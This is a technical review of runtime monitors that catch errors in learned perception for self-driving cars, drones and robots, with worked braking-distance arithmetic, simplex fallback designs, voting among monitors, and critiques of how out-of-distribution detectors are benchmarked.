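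If the camera is 1.5 metres above the road, the box around a person 1.8 metres tall should be 1.2 times as tall as the distance from its base up to the horizon. If the base is 75 pixels below the horizon, the box should be about 90 pixels tall. A box only 30 pixels tall would mean the object is 60 centimetres tall, and so more likely to be a traffic cone than a pedestrian. SMIRK's rule that pedestrians do not fly follows from the same geometry, since anything that stands on a flat road has its base below the horizon.

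Real roads and cars break these assumptions. If the focal length is 1,000 pixels, a car that pitches by one degree when it brakes shifts the horizon by about 17 pixels. The monitor's estimate of the same person's height could then range from about 1.5 to 2.3 metres, so the monitor can only reject gross errors. A hill or a person on a footbridge can cause a false alarm even when the car is level.

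A monitor can also learn from data what is normal. Ferreira and colleagues describe one by Chen and colleagues that learns the usual box sizes at each position in the image and how labels usually change from frame to frame. Another, by Guérin and colleagues, is meant for production lines, where objects move in a regular cycle. It estimates how probable a box is at a given place and time and discards improbable ones. Streets have no such cycle, so a monitor used there has to accept a much wider range of movements.

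### Checking one sensor against another

A second sensor can reveal an object that the network misses. Ferreira and colleagues cite work by Zhou and colleagues that uses lidar to check a segmentation map, in which a network labels every pixel of a camera image. The monitor tests whether the map and the lidar points agree geometrically. For example, lidar points in an area labelled "road" should lie close to a flat surface, so if a cluster rises half a metre above it, the label is probably wrong.

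In another study that the survey cites, Ramanagopal and colleagues used a second camera to look for missed objects. The two cameras produce similar images, so if the network detects a pedestrian in one image but not in the corresponding place in the other, it may have missed a person in the second image or falsely detected one in the first. The disagreement alone does not show which error occurred.

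Kang and colleagues compared a lidar network with a camera network by projecting the lidar's three-dimensional boxes onto the image and counting those that overlapped no camera box. At least one network was wrong in 98% of the 50 alarms they checked. Their example code looks only for lidar boxes that have no overlapping camera box, so a pedestrian found only by the camera network would not raise an alarm.

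These checks work for geometry because each sensor measures where surfaces are, regardless of what the objects are. A lidar that returns points from 12 metres ahead shows that something is there, even if no network can identify it. Pure classification gives the sensors no common quantity to compare. Two traffic signs with the same shape but different speed limits reflect lidar beams from the same positions, so the lidar cannot be used to check which number the camera network should have read. Ferreira and colleagues therefore consider simple sensor signals inadequate for monitoring purely semantic tasks. The monitor would need a second classifier, which would also make errors.

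### Comparing perception models in a moving car

A monitor that flagged every disagreement between two perception networks would raise alarms almost constantly. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, ran a camera network and a lidar network on the same nuScenes scenes and recorded which of them found each labelled object. Only one of the two networks found the object in 31% of the 187,544 cases. That is an average of nearly ten disagreements per frame over 6,019 frames, not counting false detections.

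*Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) compares the outputs of different perception models only for objects the car could soon hit. Its Function Monitor computes a Safe Zone around the car from the car's speed, steering angle, braking distance and size. For each object inside the zone, the monitor compares the class, distance and bounding-box dimensions that the models report. If these differ by more than the tolerances derived from a hazard analysis, the monitor raises a flag, and a voting component excludes the inconsistent model before the system merges the remaining outputs.

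The design requires a majority of the models to confirm each object in the zone. If only one of three models detects a pedestrian, the merged output would leave the pedestrian out, although the disagreement would still raise the flag. Safety would then depend on how the car responds to the flag.

Aslam and colleagues tested the monitor in a parking lot with a Volkswagen ID.3. They placed a box with a picture of a car on it in the vehicle's path. The camera model classified the picture as a truck, while the lidar model recognised no vehicle. When the box entered the Safe Zone, the monitor raised a flag and the car made an emergency stop. This shows that the parts work together on a real vehicle. However, two disagreeing models cannot form a majority, and the monitor could not tell which one was right.

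A separate Anomaly Monitor flagged a person lying on the ground, a posture missing from the training data, and stopped raising the alarm after retraining on the recorded scene. Aslam and colleagues call the whole evaluation qualitative. They report no detection or false alarm rate and have not yet validated the planned switch to a simpler perception system.

### Rules in temporal logic

Ordinary language becomes too vague as the number of rules grows. For example, "a pedestrian must not disappear" does not specify a time period or whether the pedestrian may walk out of view. Temporal logic removes the ambiguity by combining statements with exactly defined operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until".

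Most temporal logics assume a fixed list of measured quantities, such as speed and distance, but the number of objects a perception network reports can change from frame to frame. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues, 2022) introduces Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic, which adds statements about objects and the regions they occupy. For instance, an engineer can require that every pedestrian box away from the edge of the image overlap a pedestrian box in the next frame. Some rules of this kind can be checked without ground truth. Hekmatnejad and colleagues identified a part of the logic that a computer can check efficiently on recorded drives, but not during operation.

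A monitor in a moving car has trouble checking a rule that something will "eventually" happen, because the outcome still lies in the future. Past-time logic refers only to what has already occurred, such as whether a pedestrian was within 5 metres at any moment in the last second. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (2026) applies it to camera images. One version of its monitor predicts by what margin each basic condition in a fixed list holds over time, then combines the predictions for any rule the engineer chooses. A single conformal calibration covers every rule that uses these conditions, so a new rule requires no retraining. A simpler version predicts only the current margins and builds up the history itself. In a test with a pedestrian at a crossroads, the simpler version gave tighter bounds for rules about short periods,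 but the first version gave bounds up to four times tighter for long ones. Both met their guarantee on real driving data from Waymo.

### Rules over learned representations

Some conditions, such as whether a robot's gripper is holding an object, are hard to express with boxes and distances, and checking them would normally require training another classifier. Embedding Temporal Logic, introduced in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), uses reference images instead. A pretrained encoder turns the reference images and the current camera image into embeddings, and a statement counts as true if the current image's embedding is within a threshold distance of the nearest reference.

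The statements then combine as in other temporal logics. If A and B stand for reaching two places, the formula F(A ∧ F B) means that the car eventually reaches the first place and, at that moment or later, the second.

In one example, a robot must never grasp an object, and the reference images show the object ungrasped. The threshold is 0.409, and the distances in four successive frames are 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. The first three satisfy the rule by shrinking margins of 0.082, 0.035 and 0.006. The fourth, from the frame where the gripper holds the object, breaks it. Because the monitor computes a margin as well as a verdict, an engineer could set it to warn when the margin becomes small, before the rule is broken.

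There are two ways to set the threshold from labelled recordings. One picks the value with the best F1 score, which is high only if the monitor recognises most frames that show the situation and seldom reports it wrongly. The other uses conformal prediction, which takes the largest distance in each recording among the frames that truly show the situation, then sets the threshold high enough to cover this distance in a chosen share of new recordings. On a simulated car that had to reach a goal, the conformal threshold raised the share of relevant frames recognised from 83% to 93%, but precision fell from 87% to 79%.

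With the first method, single statements about the simulated car reached F1 scores of 0.80 to 0.85, and the monitor judged the "A, then B" rule correctly in every episode. Kapoor and colleagues also tested simulated robot arms, comparing their monitor with PCA-kmeans and logpZO, two methods that measure how unusual an embedding is:

| Task | Embedding Temporal Logic | Strongest other method |
|---|---|---|
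| Stacking blocks | 0.897 | 0.852 |
| Sorting blocks | 0.593 | 0.585 |
| Picking and placing | 0.961 | 0.992 |

On recordings of real robots, the monitor's average F1 score was 0.813, compared with 0.390 for Qwen2-VL, a model that answers questions about images. The monitor put the phases of the task in the right order in four of five recordings, and failed in the other because the encoder gave similar representations to different phases. Five recordings is a small sample, and the comparison used a small version of Qwen2-VL from 2024, so the gap to a current model could be much narrower.

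These experiments measure how well embedding distances can substitute for the true state of the world, not how many of a separate perception network's errors the monitor would catch.

### A driving model's stated reasoning

Some recent driving models write out their reasoning and then plan a path, so a monitor can check whether the two agree. Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, collected 150 such pairs from Nvidia's Alpamayo 1.5 in simulation and judged the reasoning sound in 100 of them. The path contradicted the reasoning in 26 of these 100 pairs, and 7 of the 26 paths were unsafe, compared with 2 of the other 74. The best monitor, which gave a large language model the path's position relative to the lane, flagged 21 of the 26 contradictions and 4 consistent pairs. The sample supports a link between contradiction and danger but is too small to show precisely how strong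 it is, since 7 out of 26 is compatible with a true rate of about 12% to 48%. Yu and colleagues chose the pairs for variety, so the rates do not apply to ordinary driving, and one person labelled most of them. People also removed the 50 pairs with unsound reasoning beforehand, including another 8 unsafe paths, whereas a monitor on the road would have to identify unsound reasoning by itself.

### When the sources fail together

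Like the networks in an ensemble, sensors that make the same mistake agree with each other. Two cameras of the same type, feeding the same network, will often miss the same person in the same shadow. Lidar works differently from a camera, so its errors should overlap less, and the counts by Cao and colleagues show by how much. All figures are percentages, and the last column shows how many of the objects that the camera network missed were found by the lidar network:

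| Distance | Both found the object | Only camera | Only lidar | Neither | Camera misses found by lidar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 m | 70.9 | 10.4 | 13.5 | 5.2 | 72 |
| 10–30 m | 46.2 | 11.3 | 22.8 | 19.7 | 54 |
| 30–50 m | 30.2 | 7.7 | 26.9 | 35.2 | 43 |
| Over 50 m | 19.1 | 3.8 | 18.8 | 58.3 | 24 |
| All | 37.8 | 8.6 | 22.4 | 31.2 | 42 |

A lidar check on the camera network would therefore be most useful close to the car, where there is least time to react. For pedestrians at all distances, it would catch only 36% of the camera network's misses. If the two networks failed independently, about 21% of all objects would be missed by both, but the observed figure was 31%, so a safety case that multiplied their error rates would be too optimistic. Distance explains part of the excess, since far objects are hard for both networks, but there is also an excess within 10 metres, where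 both missed 5% of objects rather than the 3% expected if they failed independently.

The exact percentages depend on the networks and the scoring. Cao and colleagues counted an object as found only if the predicted box overlapped the true one enough when seen from above, so some of the "neither" cases may be objects that a network detected but misplaced. When they substituted stronger networks, the share that both missed fell. They did not break the results down by weather, so the table does not show how much larger that share becomes in fog, which scatters the light that both sensors depend on.

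## What happens after an alarm, and how monitors are combined

An alarm makes a machine safer only if something acts on it in time. If a monitor correctly rejects a camera image but the car keeps its speed, the pedestrian ahead is in as much danger as before. Ferreira and colleagues note that most studies of these monitors don't examine what happens after the alarm. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of machines that act through learned models, warns that a single sensor, model or timing failure can defeat both the monitor and the fallback, the safer behaviour that should follow the alarm.

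### The simplex architecture

The classic design for switching to a fallback is the simplex architecture, which Lui Sha introduced for control systems. It has a high-performance controller that engineers cannot fully verify, a simple controller that they can, and a decision module that switches between them. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), it was originally meant to let engineers test new controllers safely on critical systems and update control software while the system ran. The simple controller may perform only one manoeuvre, such as the predefined roll and pull that Auto GCAS uses to keep fighter aircraft from flying into the ground (*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, 2021).

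The system has to switch to the simple controller while that controller can still prevent harm. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state recoverable if the simple controller can keep the system safe from that state onward. For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, the simple controller could apply the brakes fully. Travelling at 30 m/s and braking at 6 m/s², the car needs 30²/(2 × 6) = 75 metres to stop, so its state is recoverable if the obstacle is more than 75 metres away.

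The decision module also needs a margin because it checks only at intervals. If it checks every 0.1 seconds, the car gets 3 metres closer between checks. If the car is also accelerating at 3 m/s², its braking distance grows by 1.5 metres in that time. The module should therefore add 4.5 metres and switch at about 79.5 metres. It can return control once the system is safe and stable (*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, 2025).

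Like any classic monitor, the decision module needs a reliable distance measurement, which a neural network may not provide. Ferreira and colleagues would like to see simplex designs for learned perception, but point out that it is hard to build a simple controller that works without learned perception. Vision-based systems therefore usually hand control to a person or brake hard.

### A lidar check beneath a driving network

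*Perception Simplex* (2022) describes a separate safety layer that checks only whether obstacles exist. A learned system drives the car, while the safety layer finds obstacles by grouping lidar points with a conventional algorithm. If the learned system misses an obstacle that the car could hit, the safety layer abandons the trip and stops the car.

The algorithm is certain to detect an obstacle of height *y* at distance *x* if *y* ≥ *kx* + *b*, where *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the settings. This bound limits the car's speed, because the car must be able to stop before it reaches the obstacle. With *k* = 0.02 and *b* = 0.1 metres, for example, the algorithm is certain to detect an obstacle 0.9 metres tall from 40 metres away. A car that brakes at 6 m/s² could then drive at no more than √(2 × 6 × 40) ≈ 22 m/s, even if it braked without delay. For an obstacle half a metre tall, the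 limit would be about 15 m/s.

A safety layer that knows nothing about lanes also stops for obstacles beside the car's path. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, therefore let it use the lane boundaries that the driving system detects. It brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, only releases the accelerator for one in an adjacent lane, and ignores the rest. They tested three designs in a simulator, with a driving system that failed to react to a stationary obstacle:

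| Design | Runs with a collision, obstacle in the car's lane | Trips completed, obstacle in a neighbouring lane |
|---|---|---|
| Driving system alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| With Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| With Perception Simplex and lane boundaries | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The roads had no other traffic and the weather was clear. The guarantee assumes working sensors and brakes, and it does not cover obstacles that cross the road or approach the car. When the obstacle was in the car's lane, both safety layers prevented the collision by stopping, so the car never completed a trip with either one. In a separate simulation, the safety layer sent the obstacle's position to the route planner before braking, and the car completed 29 of 39 runs.

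Using the lane boundaries also lets errors in them affect the safety layer. Bansal and colleagues argue that the guarantee still holds, because a car that misjudges its lane is unsafe anyway. But when the driving system gets both the lane and the obstacle wrong, their formulas give a higher probability of failure with lane boundaries than with the original safety layer. If each error has a 50% chance of passing from one component to the next, the probability of failure is 50% with the original safety layer, 62.5% with lane boundaries and 75% with no safety layer. In the tests, both outputs came from the same driving model, so fog could plausibly degrade them together.

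### Slowing, stopping and handing over

Stopping safely requires working brakes and a safe place to stand still, which a motorway lane is not. If a car brakes at 6 m/s² from 30 m/s, and the driver behind is travelling at the same speed, takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard, the gap shrinks by 45 metres. The cars collide if they were 30 metres apart. If the first car slows at only 2 m/s² and the driver behind responds as before, the gap shrinks by about 3.4 metres. Gentle slowing therefore suits an alarm about fog or a dirty lens, but at that rate the car needs 225 metres to stop, which is much too far if a pedestrian is 80 metres ahead.

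Other machines have no simple way to stop. An aircraft on its landing approach has to climb away and try again, which takes fuel and clear airspace. A robot carrying a mug may first have to put it down, and *Physical AI* notes that this requires a suitable surface and a feasible way to reach it.

Handing over control works only if a person is paying attention and has time to understand the scene. If the driver needs eight seconds, a car at 30 m/s travels 240 metres before they take over. Unless the car has a fallback, it has to drive itself over that distance using the perception that the monitor has just rejected. An earlier warning gives the driver more time. Ferreira and colleagues describe a monitor by Gurau and colleagues that hands over control when it predicts poor perception, and another by Kuhn and colleagues that learns from past sequences in which a car's automation disengaged.

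The person can also be a remote operator. In the design by Aslam and colleagues, the operator receives live camera and lidar data and can change the driving mode, stop the car or steer it. The car takes back control only after the operator confirms that the problem is over. This relies on a data connection, so the car still needs to be able to react safely on its own if it loses that connection.

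### Repairing or replacing the perception

A machine may not need to stop if it can restore good perception. Software can remove haze, noise or water drops from an image, correct its exposure, or fill in damaged pixels. Ferreira and colleagues found methods for each of these, but most remove only one kind of damage, so the monitor has to identify the cause first. Repair can also hide a danger, because a network that fills in damaged pixels uses content that usually appears in such places. It could fill in road where a pedestrian is standing, and the perception network would then receive an image that looks undamaged.

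A backup sensor provides real measurements, but it has to be ready for use and unaffected by whatever caused the alarm. Ferreira and colleagues also suggest using a higher-resolution sensor for the uncertain part of a scene. Such a sensor may be too slow or use too much energy to run all the time.

Aslam and colleagues plan to replace the learned perception entirely after an anomaly alarm. Their fallback groups lidar points into clusters and fits shapes to them, treating rectangles as vehicles and cylinders as pedestrians. The rules are predictable, but they cover only the shapes that engineers anticipated. For example, the person lying on the ground who triggered the alarm in the car-park test might not fit the pedestrian shape.

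After an alarm, a less specific label is sometimes enough. If a network gives "car" 0.48, "truck" 0.45 and everything else 0.07, neither label is reliable, but "vehicle" has a combined score of 0.93. Ferreira and colleagues propose this reaction but do not test it. It works only if the machine can act safely without the finer distinction. A planner that receives "vehicle" should allow for the length of a truck, because assuming the length of a car could make it pull in too early after overtaking. If the scores are split between "pedestrian" and "traffic cone", the only common class may be "obstacle", and the car would have to brake as if for a pedestrian.

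### Waiting for more frames

Designers can suppress brief false alarms by requiring several suspicious frames in a row, but the car keeps moving in the meantime. With five frames at ten frames a second, the wait can last 0.5 seconds, counted from a hazard that appears just after a frame. At 30 m/s, the car travels 15 metres before braking can begin. The table adds 0.2 seconds for computing and 0.2 seconds for the brakes to respond:

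| Stage | Alarm after one frame | Alarm after five frames |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for frames | 3 m | 15 m |
| Computing | 6 m | 6 m |
| Brake response | 6 m | 6 m |
| Braking at 6 m/s² | 75 m | 75 m |
| Total | 90 m | 102 m |

If a pedestrian is just over 90 metres ahead, the car stops in time with the one-frame rule but hits the pedestrian at about 12 m/s (43 km/h) with the five-frame rule.

The benefit of waiting depends on how false alarms are spread over time. The next table is for a detector that rejects 1% of correct outputs and 80% of wrong ones, with every frame independent of the others:

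| Suspicious frames required in a row | Distance travelled while waiting | Average time between false alarms | Chance that a lasting error triggers the alarm without further delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 m | 10 seconds | 80% |
| 2 | 6 m | 17 minutes | 64% |
| 3 | 9 m | 28 hours | 51% |
| 5 | 15 m | 32 years | 33% |

Real frames are not independent, because successive images are nearly identical. A shadow that causes a false alarm in one frame will often cause one in the next. Waiting filters out random sensor noise but not a false alarm that lasts two seconds, so the 32-year figure is far too optimistic.

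A rule that requires three suspicious frames out of the last five can still raise the alarm when the detector misses one or two. With the same detector, it has a 94% chance of raising the alarm by the fifth frame of a lasting error, compared with 33% for a rule that requires five in a row. The car can also respond in stages. If it slows at 2 m/s² from the first suspicious frame and brakes fully after the fifth, it recovers about 4 of the 12 metres lost by waiting. A false alarm then slows the car slightly instead of causing an emergency stop.

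### Computing time and memory

A monitor that cannot keep up with the camera adds to the delay. Zimmermann and colleagues suggested checking only every few frames to save computation. If a monitor checks every third frame, five suspicious results can take 1.5 seconds, in which a car at 30 m/s travels 45 metres. The monitor's slowest case matters more than its average. If it usually takes 50 milliseconds but occasionally takes 400, the car can travel 12 metres before it produces a result. Running the monitor on the same processor as the perception network may also slow the network.

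Memory requirements vary just as much. A nearest-neighbour monitor that stores 1,280 values for each of 50,000 training images needs 256 megabytes at four bytes per value. A single box around the same data needs a lower and an upper limit for each of the 1,280 values, which makes 2,560 numbers, or about 10 kilobytes. The box is much cruder, but a small onboard computer can check it in every frame.

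### Preparing the fallback before the alarm

Some recent robotics work avoids part of the delay by preparing the reaction in advance. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) presents FORTRESS, which plans a safe route to a fallback location after a monitor's alarm. During normal flight, a drone running FORTRESS uses one model to find possible landing places in images, such as empty flat roofs, and a language model to list possible dangers, such as "near human" or "high temperature".

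FORTRESS then needs a quick way to recognise these dangers. It turns short descriptions of the objects near a location into embeddings and measures how far they are from the embedding of each danger. A location counts as unsafe if

1 − cos(*e*, *e*_danger) < Δ

where *e* is the location's embedding and *e*_danger that of the danger. The threshold Δ is set so that a chosen share of known safe descriptions lie at least that far away. This allows FORTRESS to accept a ladder but reject a person standing on one. After the alarm, a planner searches for a route that avoids unsafe places, and tries another landing place if it finds none. Ganai and colleagues measured the average times on a real drone:

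| Computation | When | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Finding landing places | Before the alarm | 5.8 s |
| Listing dangers | Before the alarm | 3.7 to 15.7 s, depending on the model |
| Calibrating thresholds | Before the alarm | 3.9 to 5.4 s |
| Checking for dangers | After the alarm | 0.011 s |
| Planning the route | After the alarm | 1.3 s |

A drone can often hover for 1.3 seconds, but a car at 30 m/s would travel 38 metres in that time. In simulation, FORTRESS produced safe, successful plans for landing on roofs more than 90% of the time. One comparison method planned routes close to fire engines and people, and another avoided every detected object and often found no route. These tests began after the alarm, so they measure the fallback and not the detector. The danger check depended heavily on the embedding model. On data from a walking robot, its accuracy, averaged over safe and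 unsafe scenes, ranged from 66% to 90% across the three models that Ganai and colleagues highlighted.

*RoboMonitor* (2026) tests detection and recovery together, although the monitor tracks a robot's progress through a task, not just its perception. In 40 trials of a real packing task, the monitor detected 15 of 18 failures, and predefined recovery actions corrected 13 of those 15. The robot completed 35 trials, and the monitor never triggered a recovery by mistake. Because there were only 18 failures, the true detection rate could plausibly be from 59% to 96%. Each check took about 0.2 seconds, which is acceptable when the robot can try again.

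*FRAMES* (2026) links alarms to reactions within each skill of a humanoid robot. Each physical skill has a list of conditions for starting, success and failure. A monitor checks these conditions periodically, and a failure interrupts the skill and starts a recovery program. Engineers therefore have to define failure for each skill before the robot uses it, which is easier when the failure is a dropped object than when it is a pedestrian the network didn't detect.

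### Combining several monitors

In a series, an input has to pass every monitor, so a single rejection raises an alarm. Dario and colleagues arranged their runway monitors in series to check the aircraft's position first, then the image properties, and then the network's activations. In their tests, adding monitors caught more errors but also rejected more correct outputs.

The order of the checks affects computation and speed, but not which inputs the series rejects. Position and image checks need little computation and can run before the perception network, so rejecting an input early avoids running the network and lets the reaction start sooner. The time budget has to allow for the slight delay the checks add to inputs that pass them all. Dario and colleagues add that activation monitors are less dependable on badly corrupted images, so it makes sense to remove those images first. Which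 check raised the alarm can also guide the reaction. For example, a blurred image may call for a backup camera, which would not help an aircraft outside its landing cone.

In a vote, the designer chooses how many monitors have to reject an output. The table shows the effect for three monitors that each detect 80% of errors and reject 5% of correct outputs, and that make their mistakes independently:

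| Alarm if | Errors detected | Correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One particular monitor rejects | 80% | 5% |
| Any of the three rejects | 99.2% | 14.3% |
| At least two reject | 89.6% | 0.7% |
| All three reject | 51.2% | 0.01% |

Rejecting an output when any one of the three monitors rejects it raises both the share of errors detected and the share of correct outputs rejected, while requiring all three to reject it lowers both. A majority vote appears to improve on a single monitor on both measures if the monitors' mistakes are independent. If the monitors all miss the same errors, the vote detects no more than one monitor does. In the worst case, with the same individual rates, a majority vote would detect only 70% of errors and reject 7.5% of correct outputs, both worse than a single monitor.

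Using varied data can reduce such shared errors. For an aircraft that taxis by camera, Cofer and colleagues combined other sensors, conventional image processing and an image-reconstruction monitor. Ferreira and colleagues consider such combinations promising but found no established method for choosing them. A designer therefore has to measure how often the chosen monitors miss the same errors, which cannot be determined from their individual scores.

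## Scoring detectors on test data

Researchers usually test a detector on stored images, not in a moving vehicle. They decide which cases the detector should reject, called positives, and collect images of both these and the cases it should accept. They then run the detector on the images and summarize its decisions in a score. Some researchers count every unfamiliar input as a positive, while others count every input the network gets wrong. Ferreira and colleagues point out in their survey that the same images can be used for either test, because only the labels change.

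### Where unfamiliar images come from

The easiest source of unfamiliar test inputs is a second dataset with different classes. For example, researchers train a network on CIFAR-10, which contains animals and vehicles, and test the detector on SVHN, which contains house numbers. They assume that the detector reacts to the new classes, but it can also separate the two datasets by differences in sharpness, colour and background.

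Withholding classes from a single dataset avoids this problem, since all the images come from the same source. The method assumes that the withheld classes resemble the new objects a machine will meet, and that the network has never seen them. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a test on documents and text that broke the second assumption. The "unfamiliar" class had been in the training data, so the detector correctly treated it as familiar and scored 0.326, worse than chance. When the class was absent from training, the score was 0.911.

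*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) also tests networks on subclasses withheld from training. A network might learn "ape" from some kinds of ape and then be tested on others. It can still give the right answer, which it can't do when the whole class is new. Of all these tests, this one is closest to the case of a pedestrian in an unfamiliar winter coat.

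Researchers imitate covariate shift by digitally adding noise, blur, fog or snow to ordinary test images. This assumes that artificial fog affects the network and the detector in the same way as real fog. That assumption can fail badly. For example, the best monitor tested by Keser and colleagues missed real rain far more often than synthetic rain. Driving simulators such as CARLA can change the weather and light of a whole scene, but every image is artificial, including those representing normal conditions.

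To create manipulated test images, an algorithm searches for small pixel changes that make the network fail. The usual algorithms don't try to evade the detector, so tests that use only these manipulations overstate how well the detector protects against an attacker who knows about it.

None of these methods settles where "unfamiliar" begins. Guérin and colleagues cite a finding by Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun that even ordinary test images lie outside the region spanned by the training images. Strictly, then, only the training images are certain to be familiar. Wang and colleagues tried to reduce the ambiguity by having two people judge each image and keeping only those that both called unfamiliar. Guérin and colleagues reply that images that are difficult for people are not necessarily difficult for a network.

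### Scoring detectors on the network's errors

The choice of label reverses the verdict on two of the four possible cases:

| Input | Network's answer | A rejection, scored on unfamiliar inputs | A rejection, scored on errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | right | false alarm | false alarm |
| Familiar | wrong | false alarm | correct |
| Unfamiliar | right | correct | false alarm |
| Unfamiliar | wrong | correct | correct |

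Guérin and colleagues want researchers to score detectors on how well they catch the network's errors, because that is a monitor's purpose and the test images are already labelled. To find out whether the choice matters in practice, they paired each of three image collections with nine unfamiliar sets: three with new classes; three with brightened, blurred or pixelated images; and three with manipulated images. With two network designs, this gave 54 scenarios.

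They first simulated a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs by using the labels. Even with new classes, its easiest case, it caught a median of less than 93% of the network's errors. It did worse on corrupted and manipulated images.

A detector's published score depends heavily on how many unfamiliar images the researchers mixed into the test set. Suppose the set contains 10,000 ordinary CIFAR-10 images, of which the network gets 6.3% wrong, and 10,000 images of new classes, which it cannot get right. A perfect detector of new classes catches 10,000 of the 10,630 errors, or 94%. If the set contains only 100 images of new classes, the same detector catches 100 of 730 errors, or 14%. It could therefore do much worse than its published score on a machine that seldom meets new objects.

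The perfect detector also rejects correct answers when images are corrupted. On the brightened images described earlier, where the network was still right 55.2% of the time, it would catch 4,480 of 5,110 errors (88%) but also reject 5,520 correct answers.

Guérin and colleagues then compared six real monitors in pairs across all 54 scenarios. The monitors were the Mahalanobis distance, Outside the Box, maximum softmax, energy, and the last two combined with ReAct. Their ranking depended on whether they were scored on detecting errors or unfamiliar inputs. Outside the Box clearly had the highest detection rate for errors, but not for unfamiliar inputs. The benefit of ReAct was easier to see when the monitors were scored on errors. A developer who chose a monitor by its score on unfamiliar inputs could therefore pick the wrong one. The experiments used small photographs rather than road scenes,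 so they don't show which monitor suits a car.

Guérin and colleagues call the error label unambiguous. This is true for a classifier but less true for other networks. A network that predicts a steering angle is always slightly off, as the survey by Ferreira and colleagues notes, so someone has to decide how large an error counts as a failure. The runway detector's 20% error rate likewise depended on how much overlap Dario and colleagues required.

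### Rejecting unfamiliar inputs as a precaution

One reason to label test inputs by whether they are unfamiliar, rather than by whether the network got them wrong, is that a right answer on an unfamiliar input may be luck. Lu and colleagues write that driving software should detect unknown scenarios and hand control to a person, so that the car does not act on an arbitrary judgement. A tester who agrees will count rejecting an unfamiliar input as correct, whatever the network predicted. *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues, 2021) scores monitors on both labels, but for new classes it always counts a rejection as correct and an acceptance as unsafe.

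For a classifier, the two sides agree about new classes, since the network cannot classify them correctly. They disagree about fog, glare and other covariate shifts. If a network is right on 55% of very bright images, a designer has good reason to reject all of them, including those it gets right. Guérin and colleagues allow for this by defining a set of images as out-of-distribution if the network's accuracy on it falls below a chosen limit. This definition applies to a condition such as "very bright" and not to a single image, so it suits a monitor that watches for a lasting decline.

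The precaution also depends on detectors recognising unfamiliar inputs, which many do poorly. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested scores based on logits, such as maximum softmax and energy, with 14 networks trained on ImageNet. With thresholds set to accept 95% of familiar images, detectors using these scores also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average.

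Li and colleagues blame the training, because a network learns only the features that separate its own classes, and these may not distinguish a new class from a known one. When they trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs, the Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of 0.537, close to chance. To find the limit of any such method, they also trained a simple classifier on activations from familiar and unfamiliar images, which the developer of a real monitor could not do. When the new classes were similar to the known ones, this classifier's AUROC was more than 5 points below perfect, even with activations from the largest network they tried, a version of DINOv2.

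Li and colleagues would often prefer a network that handles mild shifts to one that flags them, and the two aims can conflict. For example, outlier exposure trains a network to make low-confidence predictions on a collection of unfamiliar images. It improved the detection of most new classes but reduced the network's accuracy on shifted images of the classes it was trained on by over 10%.

Inside the operational design domain (ODD), scoring a monitor on whether it catches the network's errors is the better default, because the machine is supposed to work there and every needless rejection makes it less useful. Outside the ODD, the precautionary view is sound. For example, when an aircraft leaves its landing cone, a monitor should reject the image even if the network has found the runway, and the tester can label that case from the specification alone.

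### An early comparison of monitors

The 2021 benchmark by Ferreira and colleagues remains useful because it covers many conditions. Its 79 test sets, built from German and Belgian traffic signs and CIFAR-10, include new classes, noise, severe sensor failures, changes in weather and lighting, and manipulated images. Ferreira and colleagues compared ODIN, Outside the Box and a monitor that tries to reconstruct each image, all attached to LeNet, a very small network by current standards.

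Their main score was the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 1 if every decision is correct, about 0 if the detector decides at random, and −1 if every decision is wrong. Accuracy can mislead when most images are familiar. If 80% of them are, a detector that never raises an alarm is 80% accurate, but its MCC is 0.

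On the three sets with new classes, the coefficients ranged from 0.01 to 0.23. The abstract concludes that the monitors were no more accurate than a random one. This is too sweeping, because the reconstruction monitor reached 0.81 on German traffic signs in heavy artificial snow, although it got −0.28 on the same signs in heavy artificial fog. No monitor was significantly better than the others over all 79 sets.

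The monitors also worsened results in normal conditions. On familiar German signs, the network's predictions alone had a coefficient of 0.96. When a monitor could reject predictions, the coefficient fell to between 0.50 and 0.64, because the monitors rejected so many correct ones.

### What the common scores measure

Most papers report AUROC, which measures how often a positive has a higher rejection score than a negative. Suppose two wrong answers (the positives) have scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and five correct answers (the negatives) have scores of 0.7, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The wrong answer has the higher score in nine of the ten possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.9.

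AUROC does not depend on a threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing methods, but it does not show how a detector performs at the threshold a machine will use. For example, two imaginary detectors can both have an AUROC of 0.8. Detector A gives 60% of the errors a higher score than any correct output but cannot tell the other 40% from correct outputs. Detector B gives all errors scores like those of the highest-scoring 40% of correct outputs. At a threshold that flags 5% of correct outputs, A catches 62% of the errors and B catches 12.5%.

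| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Errors detected at a 1% false alarm rate | 60% | 2.5% |
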